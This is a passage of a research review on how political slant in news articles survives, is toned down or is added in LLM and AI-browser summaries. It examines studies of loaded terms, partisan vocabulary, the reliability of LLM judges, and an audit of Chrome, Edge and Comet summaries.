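Better checks are possible. A checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty, covering dropped hedges, speculation presented as fact, and claims no longer attributed to a particular speaker or study. A judge using those questions should flag "the job-killing levy will force small firms to close". It would have no reason to flag "Tax-and-Spend Tara" if the reporter had used the nickname without attributing it to anyone.

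### Can loaded terms change which side a model supports?

Loaded terms could also pull the rest of an answer towards the side that uses them. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested this by putting a set of political questions called POLI-SHIFT to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three closed ones. The questions covered ten topics, including abortion, climate policy, gun control and the war in Gaza, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Not every topic applied in every country, which left 23 combinations of topic and country.

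For each topic, the researchers wrote matched pairs of questions about the same policy, using terms associated with opposite sides. In one question, they asked whether the UK should give military assistance to "the Ukrainian government in response to Russia's unprovoked invasion". In its counterpart, they used "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation" instead. For another pair, they used "undocumented migrants" in one question and "illegal immigrants" in the other.

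The ten models tested answered on a five-point scale of agreement and in up to 50 words of their own. Three of the ten then scored the written answers without knowing which model had produced them, and the researchers took the middle score.

Changing the terms moved the model's answers an average of 0.74 points on the five-point scale, always towards the side associated with the wording. In some pairs, the answer switched sides.

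| Models | Pairs reversed, multiple choice | Pairs reversed, written answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The average for closed models combines very different rates. GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in no more than 0.9%. The rate for written answers from open-weight models is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the judge. The average shift in position depended much less on the judge, but it varied by topic, from 0.28 points on immigration to 1.10 on Gaza.

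The paired terms differ in meaning as well as tone. "Unprovoked invasion" implies that the invader is at fault, while "special military operation" does not, so a model may be responding to both differences. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the effect as sensitivity to politically loaded wording.

POLI-SHIFT varied the question rather than a source document, so it bears on summaries only indirectly. It measured which side the models supported, whereas a summary doesn't have to support anyone. A user's wording can also hint at the answer they want. When the researchers told models that the user was liberal or conservative, the two sets of answers differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points. An article's wording reveals less about whoever requested the summary, so it might have a weaker effect. The experiment shows that models respond to loaded terms in a question, but it is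 conjecture that the same terms in an article would tilt the rest of a summary.

OpenAI found a similar effect in its own models. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, with five versions for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. One charged liberal question referred to "racist border militarization", and a charged conservative one began "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1 for several kinds of political bias, where lower scores were better.

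The models stayed close to objective on neutral and slightly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions increased bias more than charged conservative ones. The most common problems were presenting political opinions as the model's own instead of attributing them, covering one side more fully, and amplifying the user's charged language. The two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models.

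OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any political bias, partly because users rarely ask slanted questions. OpenAI defined bias itself and graded its own models, so independent replication would be useful. The evaluation also excluded web search, where an answer can pick up loaded terms from the pages it retrieves as well as from the user.

### What pulls the wording away from the source

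A study of nine models found that their summaries drifted towards the political centre, which copying alone wouldn't produce. Training may have taught models to prefer centrist phrasing, since developers such as Anthropic explicitly ask for neutral terminology. That would help explain why a model might change "rammed" to "passed" without being told to. But this is conjecture, because drift in the finished summaries doesn't show which stage of training caused it.

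A model also has its own habits of vocabulary, which can favour one side. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, identified 1,000 two-word terms that Democrats in the US Congress used much more than Republicans, and another 1,000 with the opposite pattern. The Democratic terms included "gun violence" and "affordable care", and the Republican ones included "illegal immigrants" and "job creators". Rozado then asked models for thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and compared how often they used each term:

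*score = distance from Democrats' usage − distance from Republicans' usage*

The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of word frequencies are identical and grows as they differ. Every chatbot tested had a negative score, which means that its language was closer to the Democrats'. Base models, which have not had the extra training that turns them into chatbots, leaned the same way but much less.

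To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated strongly (0.80, where 1 is perfect) with the media-rating company AllSides' judgements of the outlets' politics. Rozado notes that phrases such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English than "balanced budget" or "fiscal year", which could explain some of the gap between the parties without political bias. The models are also old by now, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the most recent.

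The models in Rozado's comparison had no article to summarise, so all the wording was their own. A model summarising an article can copy the article's wording instead. Its own vocabulary would probably matter most when it rephrases, and could tone down conservative sources more than liberal ones, but Rozado's comparison does not test this.

Models sometimes add loaded words that their sources lack. In the EBU and BBC study, evaluators found significant problems of this kind in 141 (6%) of the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcasters' own content. ChatGPT, for example, described Trump's methods for setting tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Perplexity wrote that Trump had used a "politically motivated formula", but neither of the articles it cited from the German broadcaster ZDF described it that way. Either phrase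 could have come from the model's own vocabulary or from another page the system had read, and the evaluators' ratings do not show which.

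## How is carry-over measured, and how far can the measurements be trusted?

Auditors measure carry-over by having the same scorer rate each source and its summary, then counting how often the score changes. The scorer can be a list of loaded terms, a trained classifier, an LLM judge (a language model that scores texts) or a person. Xia and colleagues used this design in their browser audit. Their scorers were LLM judges, which they checked against people on 25 articles and 75 summaries.

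If the possible labels are left, neutral and right, three fractions describe most of the result:

*carry-over rate = slanted articles whose summaries keep the same label ÷ all slanted articles*

*attenuation rate = slanted articles whose summaries are neutral ÷ all slanted articles*

*introduction rate = neutral articles whose summaries are slanted ÷ all neutral articles*

A left-leaning article can also get a right-leaning summary, and an auditor should count these cases separately. With a finer scale, the auditor can find summaries that lean the same way as their source but more strongly, which is also introduced slant that the third fraction doesn't count.

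The attenuation and introduction rates are easy to misread side by side because they have different denominators. Suppose 300 of 1,000 articles are slanted, the attenuation rate is 10% and the introduction rate is 5%. Then 30 summaries lost slant (10% of 300) and 35 gained it (5% of 700). Someone comparing only the two rates could conclude that the model removes slant twice as often as it adds it.

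### How a judge's mistakes turn into findings

Now suppose that all 300 slanted articles get equally slanted summaries and all 700 neutral articles get neutral ones. A judge labels each article and summary as slanted or neutral and is right 90% of the time. Its errors on the summaries are independent of its errors on the articles.

| Judge's labels | Truly slanted (300) | Truly neutral (700) | Total |
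|---|---|---|---|
| Article slanted | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| Article slanted, summary neutral | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Article neutral | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Article neutral, summary slanted | 27 | 63 | 90 |

The auditor would report that 90 of 340 slanted articles, or 26%, got neutral summaries. The apparent introduction rate, the share of neutral articles that got slanted summaries, would be 90 of 660, or 14%. Both findings are false, and together they make the model seem to reduce slant. The problem is visible in the raw counts, because the judge labelled 340 articles and 340 summaries as slanted, with 90 labels changing in each direction. If the model had removed slant, more labels would have changed from slanted to neutral than from neutral to slanted.

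Comparing the counts works only if the judge detects slant equally well in articles and summaries. Suppose it recognises 90% of slanted articles but only 80% of slanted summaries, because summaries are shorter and contain less evidence. Then 117 summaries appear to lose slant and 87 appear to gain it, a false net reduction of 30. The judge's errors are also probably not independent. A judge that overlooks "rammed" in an article will often overlook it in the summary too, and such shared errors produce fewer false changes. The 26% is therefore probably too high for a judge that is 90% accurate.

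Something like this may have happened in a study of sentiment. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 broadcast news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86% of cases, which was the study's headline result.

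On a test set of product reviews, the judge was 92% accurate. If its errors were independent, two readings of the same review would get different labels about 15% of the time. Three of the four models had measured rates of change on reviews close to that level, from 14.5% to 16.0%. The fourth, Phi-3-mini, had a rate of 34.5%, which is more than the judge's measured error rate would explain.

The direction of the changes is a better clue to whether they are real. In the news interviews, 7.3% to 8.6% of all summaries moved from neutral to negative and 8.9% to 13.1% moved from negative to neutral, so much of the movement could be noise. In the reviews, the same three models moved 6.2% to 7.4% of summaries from positive to neutral and only 1.8% to 2.6% from neutral to positive. Random error alone would not produce that imbalance, so the models probably did tone down praise, unless the judge tends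 to label short texts as neutral.

An overall accuracy figure hides the difference between missing slant and imagining it. In the example of 1,000 articles, a judge that called every text neutral would be right 70% of the time and would find no slant at all. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) therefore recommends measuring a judge's error separately for each label, on a sample that people have already labelled. With those two rates, an auditor can correct the totals:

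*true share slanted = (share labelled slanted − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)*

For the 1,000 articles this gives (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 30%, which is the true share. The auditor can do the same for the summaries, using error rates measured on summaries, and then subtract one share from the other. The difference is the net change in slant across the whole set, but it doesn't show which articles' slant changed.

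### Word lists, classifiers, judges and people

Word lists are the simplest way to measure carry-over, and anyone can check why a text got its score. But they miss selection slant entirely, and their counts and densities can conflict when one text is much shorter than the other. The copied summary of the Lind article has three loaded terms in 23 words. If the full article had 12 in 600 words, the summary would have a quarter as many loaded terms but more than six times the density, even though the model added none.

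*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) classifies short statements by their share of biased words, not counting very common words. Up to 10% is low bias, and 10% to 30% is medium. By that rule, the Lind article would be low and its copied summary medium. A better method is to list the loaded terms in the article and check how many the summary keeps, as Liscio and colleagues did with moral words. Someone still has to decide which words are loaded. Three annotators did this for *Visual Indicators* and reached an agreement of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two most experienced reached 0.61.

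A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can pick up patterns that nobody put on a list. Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx (2026), in *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News*, trained one on news articles that US politicians had shared on Twitter, using the politician's party as the label. The classifier matched human judgements of slant considerably better than older methods based on word counts. Liu and colleagues gave their left, centre and right labels the values −1, 0 and 1, which also let them measure how far a summary had moved.

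Classifiers also miss some kinds of bias. *It's All Relative* (2023) describes a model that scores bias from an article's text. It gave the news agency Reuters the lowest score of any outlet, as expected, but it also gave a low score to the *Washington Examiner*, which AllSides rates as leaning right. The model was not designed to detect that newspaper's form of bias. In an audit, such a model would give low scores to both the *Examiner*'s articles and their summaries, whether or not the summariser had carried over the slant.

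LLM judges need no training examples and can follow a written definition of slant, so they have become the usual choice for large audits. Good ones are accurate enough to use. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) tested a judge that its developers had calibrated against experts. The judge's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.79 out of 1 for identifying a text's political lean and 0.86 for deciding whether a text was neutral.

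Easy cases can make an LLM judge look more reliable than it is. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), two people and two LLM judges compared pairs of answers about international conflicts. On a random sample of pairs, Claude's agreement with the people was 0.69, close to the 0.81 between the two people. But half of the 50 pairs in the full test were selected for maximum disagreement. On that full set, Claude's agreement with the people was 0.25 lower than the people's agreement with each other, and GLM-4.7's was 0.42 lower. Summaries are likely to include many hard cases, since plain wording with a one-sided choice of facts is difficult to judge.

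A judge's labels also depend on how its instructions define bias. Auditors can test this by changing only the definition. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) does this with 24 definitions, using four models and the same 300 articles.

Researchers check the other instruments against human judgments, but people disagree too. Agreement on political lean among the experts in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* was only 0.65 to 0.68, so a model judge that disagrees with one expert may agree with another. Models can be more consistent than people. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites a finding that GPT-4 was more reliable than human coders on political stance. Consistency is useful for comparing an article with its summary, but a consistent judge can still be wrong.

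### Correcting for error in the FIFO benchmark

Pastorino and Moosavi measured their AI judges' errors and adjusted their results accordingly. Their benchmark, Frame In, Frame Out (FIFO), contains 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems. The judges, three OpenAI models, labelled each summary as framed or not framed by majority vote, counting emphasis and omission as well as wording.

An expert in framing then labelled a random sample of 320 summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. The experts' labels and the jury's had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.616. When the jury called a summary framed, the experts agreed 77.8% of the time. When it called a summary not framed, they considered it framed anyway 16.3% of the time. Pastorino and Moosavi used these two figures as weights:

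*calibrated rate = 0.778 × share labelled framed + 0.163 × share labelled not framed*

If the jury labelled 60% of a system's summaries as framed, the calibrated rate would be 0.778 × 0.60 + 0.163 × 0.40, or 53.2%. If it labelled 20% of another system's summaries as framed, the calibrated rate would be 28.6%. Calibration shrinks the gap between the two systems from 40 points to about 25. No system can have a calibrated rate below 16.3% or above 77.8%, even if the jury gives all of its summaries the same label.

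The correction assumes that the jury's errors are the same for every system. The 320 expert labels were spread over 27 systems, and about 12 labels per system is too few to check that assumption. The experts also labelled only model-written summaries, so the weights may be wrong for the human-written summaries used as a baseline.

The larger models in the benchmark, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, often had higher framing rates than the human writers. Nearly all of them exceeded the human rate of about 53% in political news, and many exceeded the human rate of 31% in health and science. Smaller models often had lower rates than the human writers, partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation clearly. All 27 systems date from before 2025, so these rates are a weak guide to current products.

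FIFO measures something different from the three transition rates. The jury did not score the BBC articles, so a framed summary could contain carry-over from the article, slant added by the AI, or both. Framing also need not be political, since "a growing scandal" over donkey meat counts as framed but favours no party.

Using three judges helps less than it seems to. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries of similar models on general answer-comparison tasks. Predictions of the juries' accuracy were off by a median of 8 to 9 percentage points when they assumed independent errors, and by less than one point when they allowed for shared errors. The three FIFO judges all came from one company, so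 they may well share some errors.

### A judge too weak to detect lost slant

In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as both raters and writers. They first asked each model to label 12,000 news articles as left, centre or right, and compared the answers with labels from AllSides. The sample had equal numbers of each label, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 48% of the time, and GPT-5 was slightly less accurate. Ministral 3 did no better than guessing.

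The nine models then summarised 1,000 other articles under four instructions: to be faithful to the article, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro judged all the summaries. When the instruction was to be faithful, its label matched the source article's AllSides label only 38% to 44% of the time, and it labelled most of the mismatched summaries as centre.

It would be easy to conclude that the models lost the slant of more than half the articles. But Gemini had struggled with full articles too, where its kappa was 0.205. With three equally common labels, kappa converts to accuracy like this:

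*accuracy = 1/3 + 2/3 × kappa = 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.205 = 47%*

If a model had returned every article unchanged, Gemini would have matched the AllSides label only about 47% of the time. For the real summaries, it matched 38% to 44% of the time, which is 3 to 9 points lower. Such a small gap could come from attenuation, from the shorter texts, or from differences between the two samples and prompts. The 38% to 44% figure mostly measures how often Gemini disagrees with AllSides.

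The drift towards the centre, which seemed to be evidence against simple copying, is doubtful for the same reason. All the closed models, including Gemini, also overused the centre label on the original articles. Comparing Gemini's label for each article with its label for that article's summary would be a more informative test, because any tendency to choose "centre" would affect both labels.

Gemini could recognise slant that a model had added on purpose. It labelled 95% of Grok 4's left-leaning summaries as left and 83% of its right-leaning ones as right. Gemini is therefore a reasonable judge of whether models follow an instruction to take sides, but a carry-over audit has to measure ordinary news articles, which are usually less blatant.

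### Outlet labels as stand-ins for article slant

Gemini and the other raters may also have been better than their scores suggest, because the AllSides labels are questionable. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected them for 34,737 articles from 73 outlets. Their paper, *We Can Detect Your Bias*, describes the labels as judgements of individual articles, but only 3.11% of the articles are labelled differently from their outlet. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (Park and Kim, 2025) uses the same dataset and describes its labels as outlet-level.

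Human ratings of individual articles look very different. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) reports how an annotator rated the articles in BASIL, the dataset built by Fan and colleagues:

| Outlet | Right | Centre | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| New York Times | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| Huffington Post | 10% | 52% | 38% |

The two datasets are not directly comparable. AllSides chooses articles to represent different sides of a story, so it may pick ones typical of their outlets. BASIL is also small. Still, 3% is low enough to suggest that many AllSides labels repeat the outlet's rating.

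Boxell and colleagues studied a much larger sample, more than nine million US newspaper articles from 2013 to 2018. Among journalists who had changed employers, the outlet accounted for 20% of the variation in slant between articles, the journalist for 8%, and the tendency of journalists to work for like-minded outlets for another 7%. Some of the remaining variation must be classifier error, but the outlet is clearly only a rough guide to the slant of any one article.

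Assuming that every article shares its outlet's slant can badly distort an audit. Suppose 100 Fox News articles have the mix of ratings in BASIL, every summary preserves its article's slant exactly, and the judge makes no mistakes. An auditor who assumes that all 100 articles lean right will conclude that 50 summaries kept the slant, 38 neutralised it and 12 reversed it, even though none of them changed it.

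Outlet labels cause a second problem when they are the training data for a classifier. The classifier can learn to recognise an outlet's house style and look up its politics, in effect, without learning anything about slant. It then does badly on outlets it has not seen, as Baly and colleagues confirmed. They removed the names of outlets and authors from the text and tested only on unfamiliar outlets. They also trained the model against a second classifier that tried to guess the outlet:

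*quantity to minimise = error in predicting slant − λ × error in guessing the outlet*

The minus sign rewards the model for representing an article in a way that hides where it came from, and λ sets the strength of that reward. This matters for an audit of summaries because a summariser normally replaces the outlet's style with its own, so a classifier that relies on style could show a drop in slant when only the style has changed.

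### Judges that share the summariser's leanings

Gemini 3 Pro was one of the nine summarisers and the only judge. A model that does both jobs may fail to detect its own slant. Suppose a summariser changes "illegal aliens" to "undocumented immigrants" because training led it to treat the second term as neutral. As a judge, it would label the summary neutral and record a reduction in slant, although it had only replaced one side's term with the other's.

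Errors of this kind all skew in the same direction, so comparing the number of summaries that gain and lose slant won't reveal them. Switching to another company's model may not help much either. Kennedy and colleagues found that the commercial models, apart from DeepSeek, largely agreed in their ratings. Rozado found a Democratic tilt in the vocabulary of every chatbot tested, which also suggests that many models have similar tendencies.

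Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, although it does support some comparisons. The two judges in *Poli-Bias* had a consistency of 0.89 when the calculation ignored any tendency of one judge to score higher than the other, and 0.74 when it included that tendency. An LLM judge may thus be more reliable for deciding which of two summarisers is more slanted than for measuring how slanted either one is.

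The best check on the judge is probably a panel of human coders with different politics who don't know which text is the article and which is the model's summary. The auditor can then report the judge's error separately for left-leaning and right-leaning texts. If the judge misses 10% of left-leaning slant and 30% of right-leaning slant, a finding that a browser "neutralises" conservative articles more often needs to be corrected for that difference before anyone interprets it.

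### Swapping one name for another

An auditor can change one detail of the source and compare the summaries of the two versions, which avoids having to score slant. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, used 157,648 news articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced one man's name with the other's throughout and had four summarisers from 2019 and 2020 summarise both versions. To see whether the results were specific to this pair, they also substituted Barack Obama and George W. Bush.

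The three systems that wrote their own sentences named Trump less often than the other presidents when the rest of the article was identical, and they were less likely to use "administration" with him. The summaries differed most when the politician was the main subject of the article. With this many articles, even tiny differences are statistically significant, so the tests are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

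Unequal treatment is not always unfair. The systems tended to call Biden "Vice President", which was reasonable for a model trained on older news but wrong in articles from 2021. Swapping names can also create false stories, such as an impeachment trial of Biden in early 2020. If a model handles such an article differently, the conflict with real events may be the cause. Zhou and Tan used "bias" to mean any significant difference between the summaries and rejected the claim that the systems were anti-Trump.

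Their test measured how models treat two people and did not examine slant in the articles. Researchers could adapt it to measure carry-over by attaching the same pejorative nickname to politicians from each party and counting how often it appears in the summaries. A text search would be enough to count exact copies of the nickname.

Park and Kim used a more recent set of models and changed only the outlet they named as an article's source. The six main models, including GPT-4.1, shifted their political label for the article towards the outlet's reputation. Invented outlet names that sounded political also shifted the labels of the five open models. Articles without a strong slant were the most susceptible.

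The outlet's name affected summaries too. With Mistral Small, the most sensitive model, the share of people and organisations presented negatively in summaries changed by an average of 16 percentage points compared with when no outlet was named. Some of that could be variation between runs, since the models chose their words with a little randomness.

The effect on labels is the more serious problem for anyone using an LLM judge. A news page usually shows the outlet's name, but a summary often leaves it out. A judge might label a Fox News article as right-leaning partly because of the name, then label an equally slanted summary as neutral because the name is missing. The auditor would then record attenuation that never happened. Deleting the outlet's name from both texts before scoring them removes this error.

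## How much slant survives when one article is summarised?

The best evidence so far suggests that most slant survives. In July 2026, Xia and colleagues published the first large audit of the summary features in web browsers. Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet toned down about 31% of the politically slanted articles they summarised. They rarely made a neutral article slanted.

### What the audit tested

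The researchers sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US outlets, published between January 2024 and June 2025. Five outlets lean left (such as CNN and the New York Times), five are centrist (such as Reuters) and five lean right (such as Fox News). In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in each browser, requested the default summary and saved it. All three browsers produced usable summaries for 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331.

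The sample leaves out some of the most partisan news. The researchers had considered including Breitbart and ZeroHedge, but the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. Of the articles in the sample, 61% were neutral and fewer than 2% were strongly slanted, so the results are mostly about mild slant in mainstream outlets.

The main judge, GPT-5.2, placed every article and summary on a five-point scale from very left to very right and rated each one's anger, fear and stance toward each party. Because it scored the text of each article, the audit did not rely on the assumption that an article has the same political slant as its outlet.

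Two people labelled 25 of the articles and their 75 summaries to check GPT-5.2's labels. The model matched one of them on 80% of the texts for ideological slant, 92% for stance toward Democrats, 82% for stance toward Republicans, 80% for anger and 74% for fear. The two people agreed with each other on 79% of the slant labels, so the model did about as well as a second person. Most of its disagreements on slant were by one step, but one step separates "neutral" from "leans left", and the main result depends on that boundary.

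The judge's instructions also limit what the audit can detect. Xia and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rate the author's own framing and to disregard views the author only quotes or describes. Fan and colleagues had found nearly half of informational bias inside quotations, so the judge may have overlooked a good deal of selection slant. It may also have labelled some summaries neutral because they attribute opinions to the author. "The author argues that the levy will destroy jobs" doesn't endorse the argument, but readers still get it. Some of the 31% could reflect this kind of attribution rather than a loss of slant.

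### How often each kind of slant survived

The table gives averages for the three browsers.

| Feature of the article | Toned down in the summary | Not toned down | Gained by summaries of articles without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideological slant | 31% | 69% | 5% |
| Stance for or against a party | 33% | 67% | 3% |
| Anger | 56% | 44% | 2% |
| Fear | 21% | 79% | 12% |

Xia and colleagues report that 2.6% of neutral articles gained ideological slant, but this is the average of the share that moved left and the share that moved right, which add up to 5.3%. The 33% for party stance is also an average, of four rates covering praise and criticism of each party. Criticism of Republicans was by far the most common of the four and the browsers toned it down least, so the figure falls to 29% if every instance counts equally.

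A "toned-down" summary is not always neutral, since the label also covers a moderately right-leaning summary of a far-right article. But about nine in ten of the toned-down summaries were fully neutral.

Slant survived better than style did. The browsers reduced the personal tone of 73% of the articles that had one, and removed clickbait or sensationalism from 87% of the few that used it. This fits the distinction between wording and selection, because a model that rewrites an article in its own flat prose will lose much of the anger and chattiness but still has to take its facts from what the reporter chose to include.

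### Could the judge have imagined the reduction?

Random error alone can't explain the results of the browser audit, because it would produce about as many false introductions as false reductions, as in the earlier worked example. Multiplying the published rates by the numbers of articles shows that an average browser turned about 1,500 slanted articles into neutral summaries and about 440 neutral articles into slanted ones. Reductions outnumber introductions by about 36 to 1 for anger, about 6 to 1 for fear and a little under 4 to 1 for party stance.

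Mistakes by the judge could still inflate the 31%. If all 440 introductions of slant were mistakes, roughly 440 of the reductions would be too, leaving about 1,050 real changes from slanted to neutral, or 19% of the slanted articles. The true rate of reduction is therefore probably between 19% and 31%, which means that between 69% and 81% of slanted articles kept their slant.

The judge may also miss more slant in summaries than in articles, which would make the measured reduction in slant even larger than the true one. Xia and colleagues reported accuracy for articles and summaries combined, so their validation does not rule this out. The differences between browsers are somewhat reassuring because the same judge scored three summaries of every article.

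| GPT-5.2's label | Articles | Edge summaries | Chrome summaries | Comet summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 2,182 | 2,294 | 2,666 |
| Neutral | 8,381 | 10,303 | 9,350 | 8,642 |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 1,292 | 2,133 | 2,469 |

The number of slanted texts fell by 36% with Edge, 18% with Chrome and only 5% with Comet. If the judge often missed slant in summaries, the drop should be large for all three browsers. Most of Edge's reduction is therefore real, unless Comet added enough slant to offset what the judge missed.

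The same table shows that the headline claim, "AI browsers reduce political bias", fits Edge and, to a lesser degree, Chrome, but overstates the effect for Comet. Comet toned down 19% of right-leaning articles, but other summaries moved to the right, so its summaries include almost exactly as many right-leaning texts as the originals. Someone who reads many Comet summaries would encounter about as much right-leaning slant as someone who reads the articles, and slightly less left-leaning slant.

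### Unequal treatment of the parties

On average, the browsers toned down praise of Republicans in 41% of cases and criticism of them in 23%. The gap appeared in all three browsers and was widest in Edge. The browsers toned down praise and criticism of Democrats at about equal rates.

| Stance in the article | Articles | Toned down by Edge | By Chrome | By Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises Republicans | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% |
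| Criticises Republicans | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| Praises Democrats | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Criticises Democrats | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% |

The raw counts look different because criticism of Republicans was five times as common as praise. An average browser toned down about 950 critical articles and only about 340 favourable ones. The ratio of criticism to praise is a better guide to what readers see. For Republicans, it was 5.0 to 1 in both the articles and Comet's summaries, 5.2 in Chrome's and 7.2 in Edge's. For Democrats, it fell from 2.8 to 1 in the articles to between 2.3 and 2.6 in the summaries. Edge's summaries as a whole were therefore noticeably more critical of Republicans than the articles were, even though most individual summaries were no harsher than their source.

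Xia and colleagues think at least part of the asymmetry comes from how reporters wrote the articles. They read 20 of them, five for each stance, along with the 60 summaries. Praise often took the form of upbeat framing or one-sided quotation, which a summariser can drop without losing the story. Criticism was more often the substance of the article. That alone would predict a similar gap for Democrats, but there isn't one. The researchers say this is because criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles that mainly praised Republicans, and side themes are easy to cut. Their labels offer some support for this explanation, since 27% of the articles that criticised Democrats also praised Republicans, while 14% of those that criticised Republicans also praised Democrats.

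This is a plausible explanation for the gap all three browsers share, though it comes from a small sample. It doesn't explain why Edge's gap is so much wider, because every browser summarised the same articles. Edge also toned down 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides almost equally. Edge's difference remained after the researchers adjusted for outlet, topic and article length.

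They then compared the three browsers' summaries of 15 articles. In one case, Comet reported that the author called it misleading to blame Trump for something. Edge first presented Trump's responsibility as an open question, then gave the author's argument. For the article on Governor Lind, the equivalent difference would be between "argues that the levy will cost jobs" and "discusses whether the levy will cost jobs".

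Most of Edge's summaries open by announcing a clear, concise summary, but in 3.5% of them the word "neutral" replaces "concise". That happened in 6.6% of summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of summaries of pro-Democratic ones. The wording is too rare to account for most of Edge's gap, but it suggests that pro-Republican articles more often prompt the model to be careful about neutrality. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may be biased toward toning down such articles more strongly. Edge may instead be reacting to tone rather than party, which they did not test. It reduced anger more often than any other browser (in 73% of angry articles), so if pro-Republican articles were more heated, it would tone them down more for that reason.

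A product's hidden instructions can also create this kind of imbalance. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested the social network X's "Explain this post" button, which uses xAI's model Grok. They reproduced the button using instructions that xAI publishes, ran it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them, and collected 1,170 claims that Grok offered as context. Of the claims about posts supporting abortion rights, 35% backed the post, compared with more than half for posts opposing them. The estimated gap was 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

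The researchers then removed the four guidelines in the product's instructions one at a time. The imbalance, which favoured conservative posts, was no longer statistically significant without the guideline that asked for "challenging mainstream narratives". That guideline had produced most of the imbalance. Microsoft's instructions for Edge are proprietary, so nobody outside the company can run the same test on it.

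The browsers' leanings also varied by subject. On immigration, they toned down 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones, and their summaries of neutral articles shifted left five times as often as right. On Israel and the Middle East, they toned down 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. An overall average hides both patterns. The exact percentages are uncertain because the subject totals are small: immigration had 528 articles, most of them presumably neutral.

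### Errors that change who said what

The researchers measured accuracy separately. In an average summary, the article supported 83% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%, and the rest contained something it neither supported nor contradicted. To identify the kinds of error, one annotator examined 880 sentences from 90 summaries and found problems in 163. Misattribution was the most common problem, with 51 cases, and only nine sentences contained an invented claim.

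Many of these came from merging speakers. In one article, a rights advocate predicted that about 200 immigration agents would begin raids in Chicago before dawn, while local officials expected only that raids would take place in several cities. A summary attributed the whole prediction to "rights advocates and local officials". Every detail is in the article, but the summary wrongly implies that officials supported the advocate's specific warning. The same error in a summary of the Lind article might attribute the opposition senator's phrase "job-killing" to "the senator and local business owners".

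Other errors made an article's slant more explicit. One article reported that someone had apparently chosen books for removal by searching for keywords. The summary added that the keywords concerned gender and diversity "rather than academic merit", which the article had only implied. Another article said Trump had made few attempts to win over Nikki Haley's supporters after the Republican primary, and the summary said he had made none. Changes like these all favour one side, but they are too small to show up when a summary is labelled left, centre or right.

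Summaries also lost context that had softened a story. The researchers examined 159 articles with a neutral tone for which all three summaries were negative, and 70 articles without fear for which all three summaries expressed it. They found that the summaries had added little and, in most cases, had kept the criticism or threat but dropped the hedges and background around it. An MSNBC article, for example, discussed a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend" cheques over 20 paragraphs, with calculations and quotations from both sides. The summaries opened with the statement that the cheques were almost certainly not coming. That may well be a fair conclusion, but readers of the summaries don't see the other side's case. The one-sided summary of the Lind article introduced slant in the same way.

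### Drift toward the outlet's politics

When the summary of a neutral article gained slant, it usually leaned toward the publisher's side. Of the neutral articles in right-leaning outlets, 9% got right-leaning summaries and 1% got left-leaning ones. In left-leaning outlets, 6% got left-leaning summaries and almost none got right-leaning ones. Articles that went against their outlet's politics lost their slant unusually often when summarised. The browsers toned down 62% of right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% in centrist ones.

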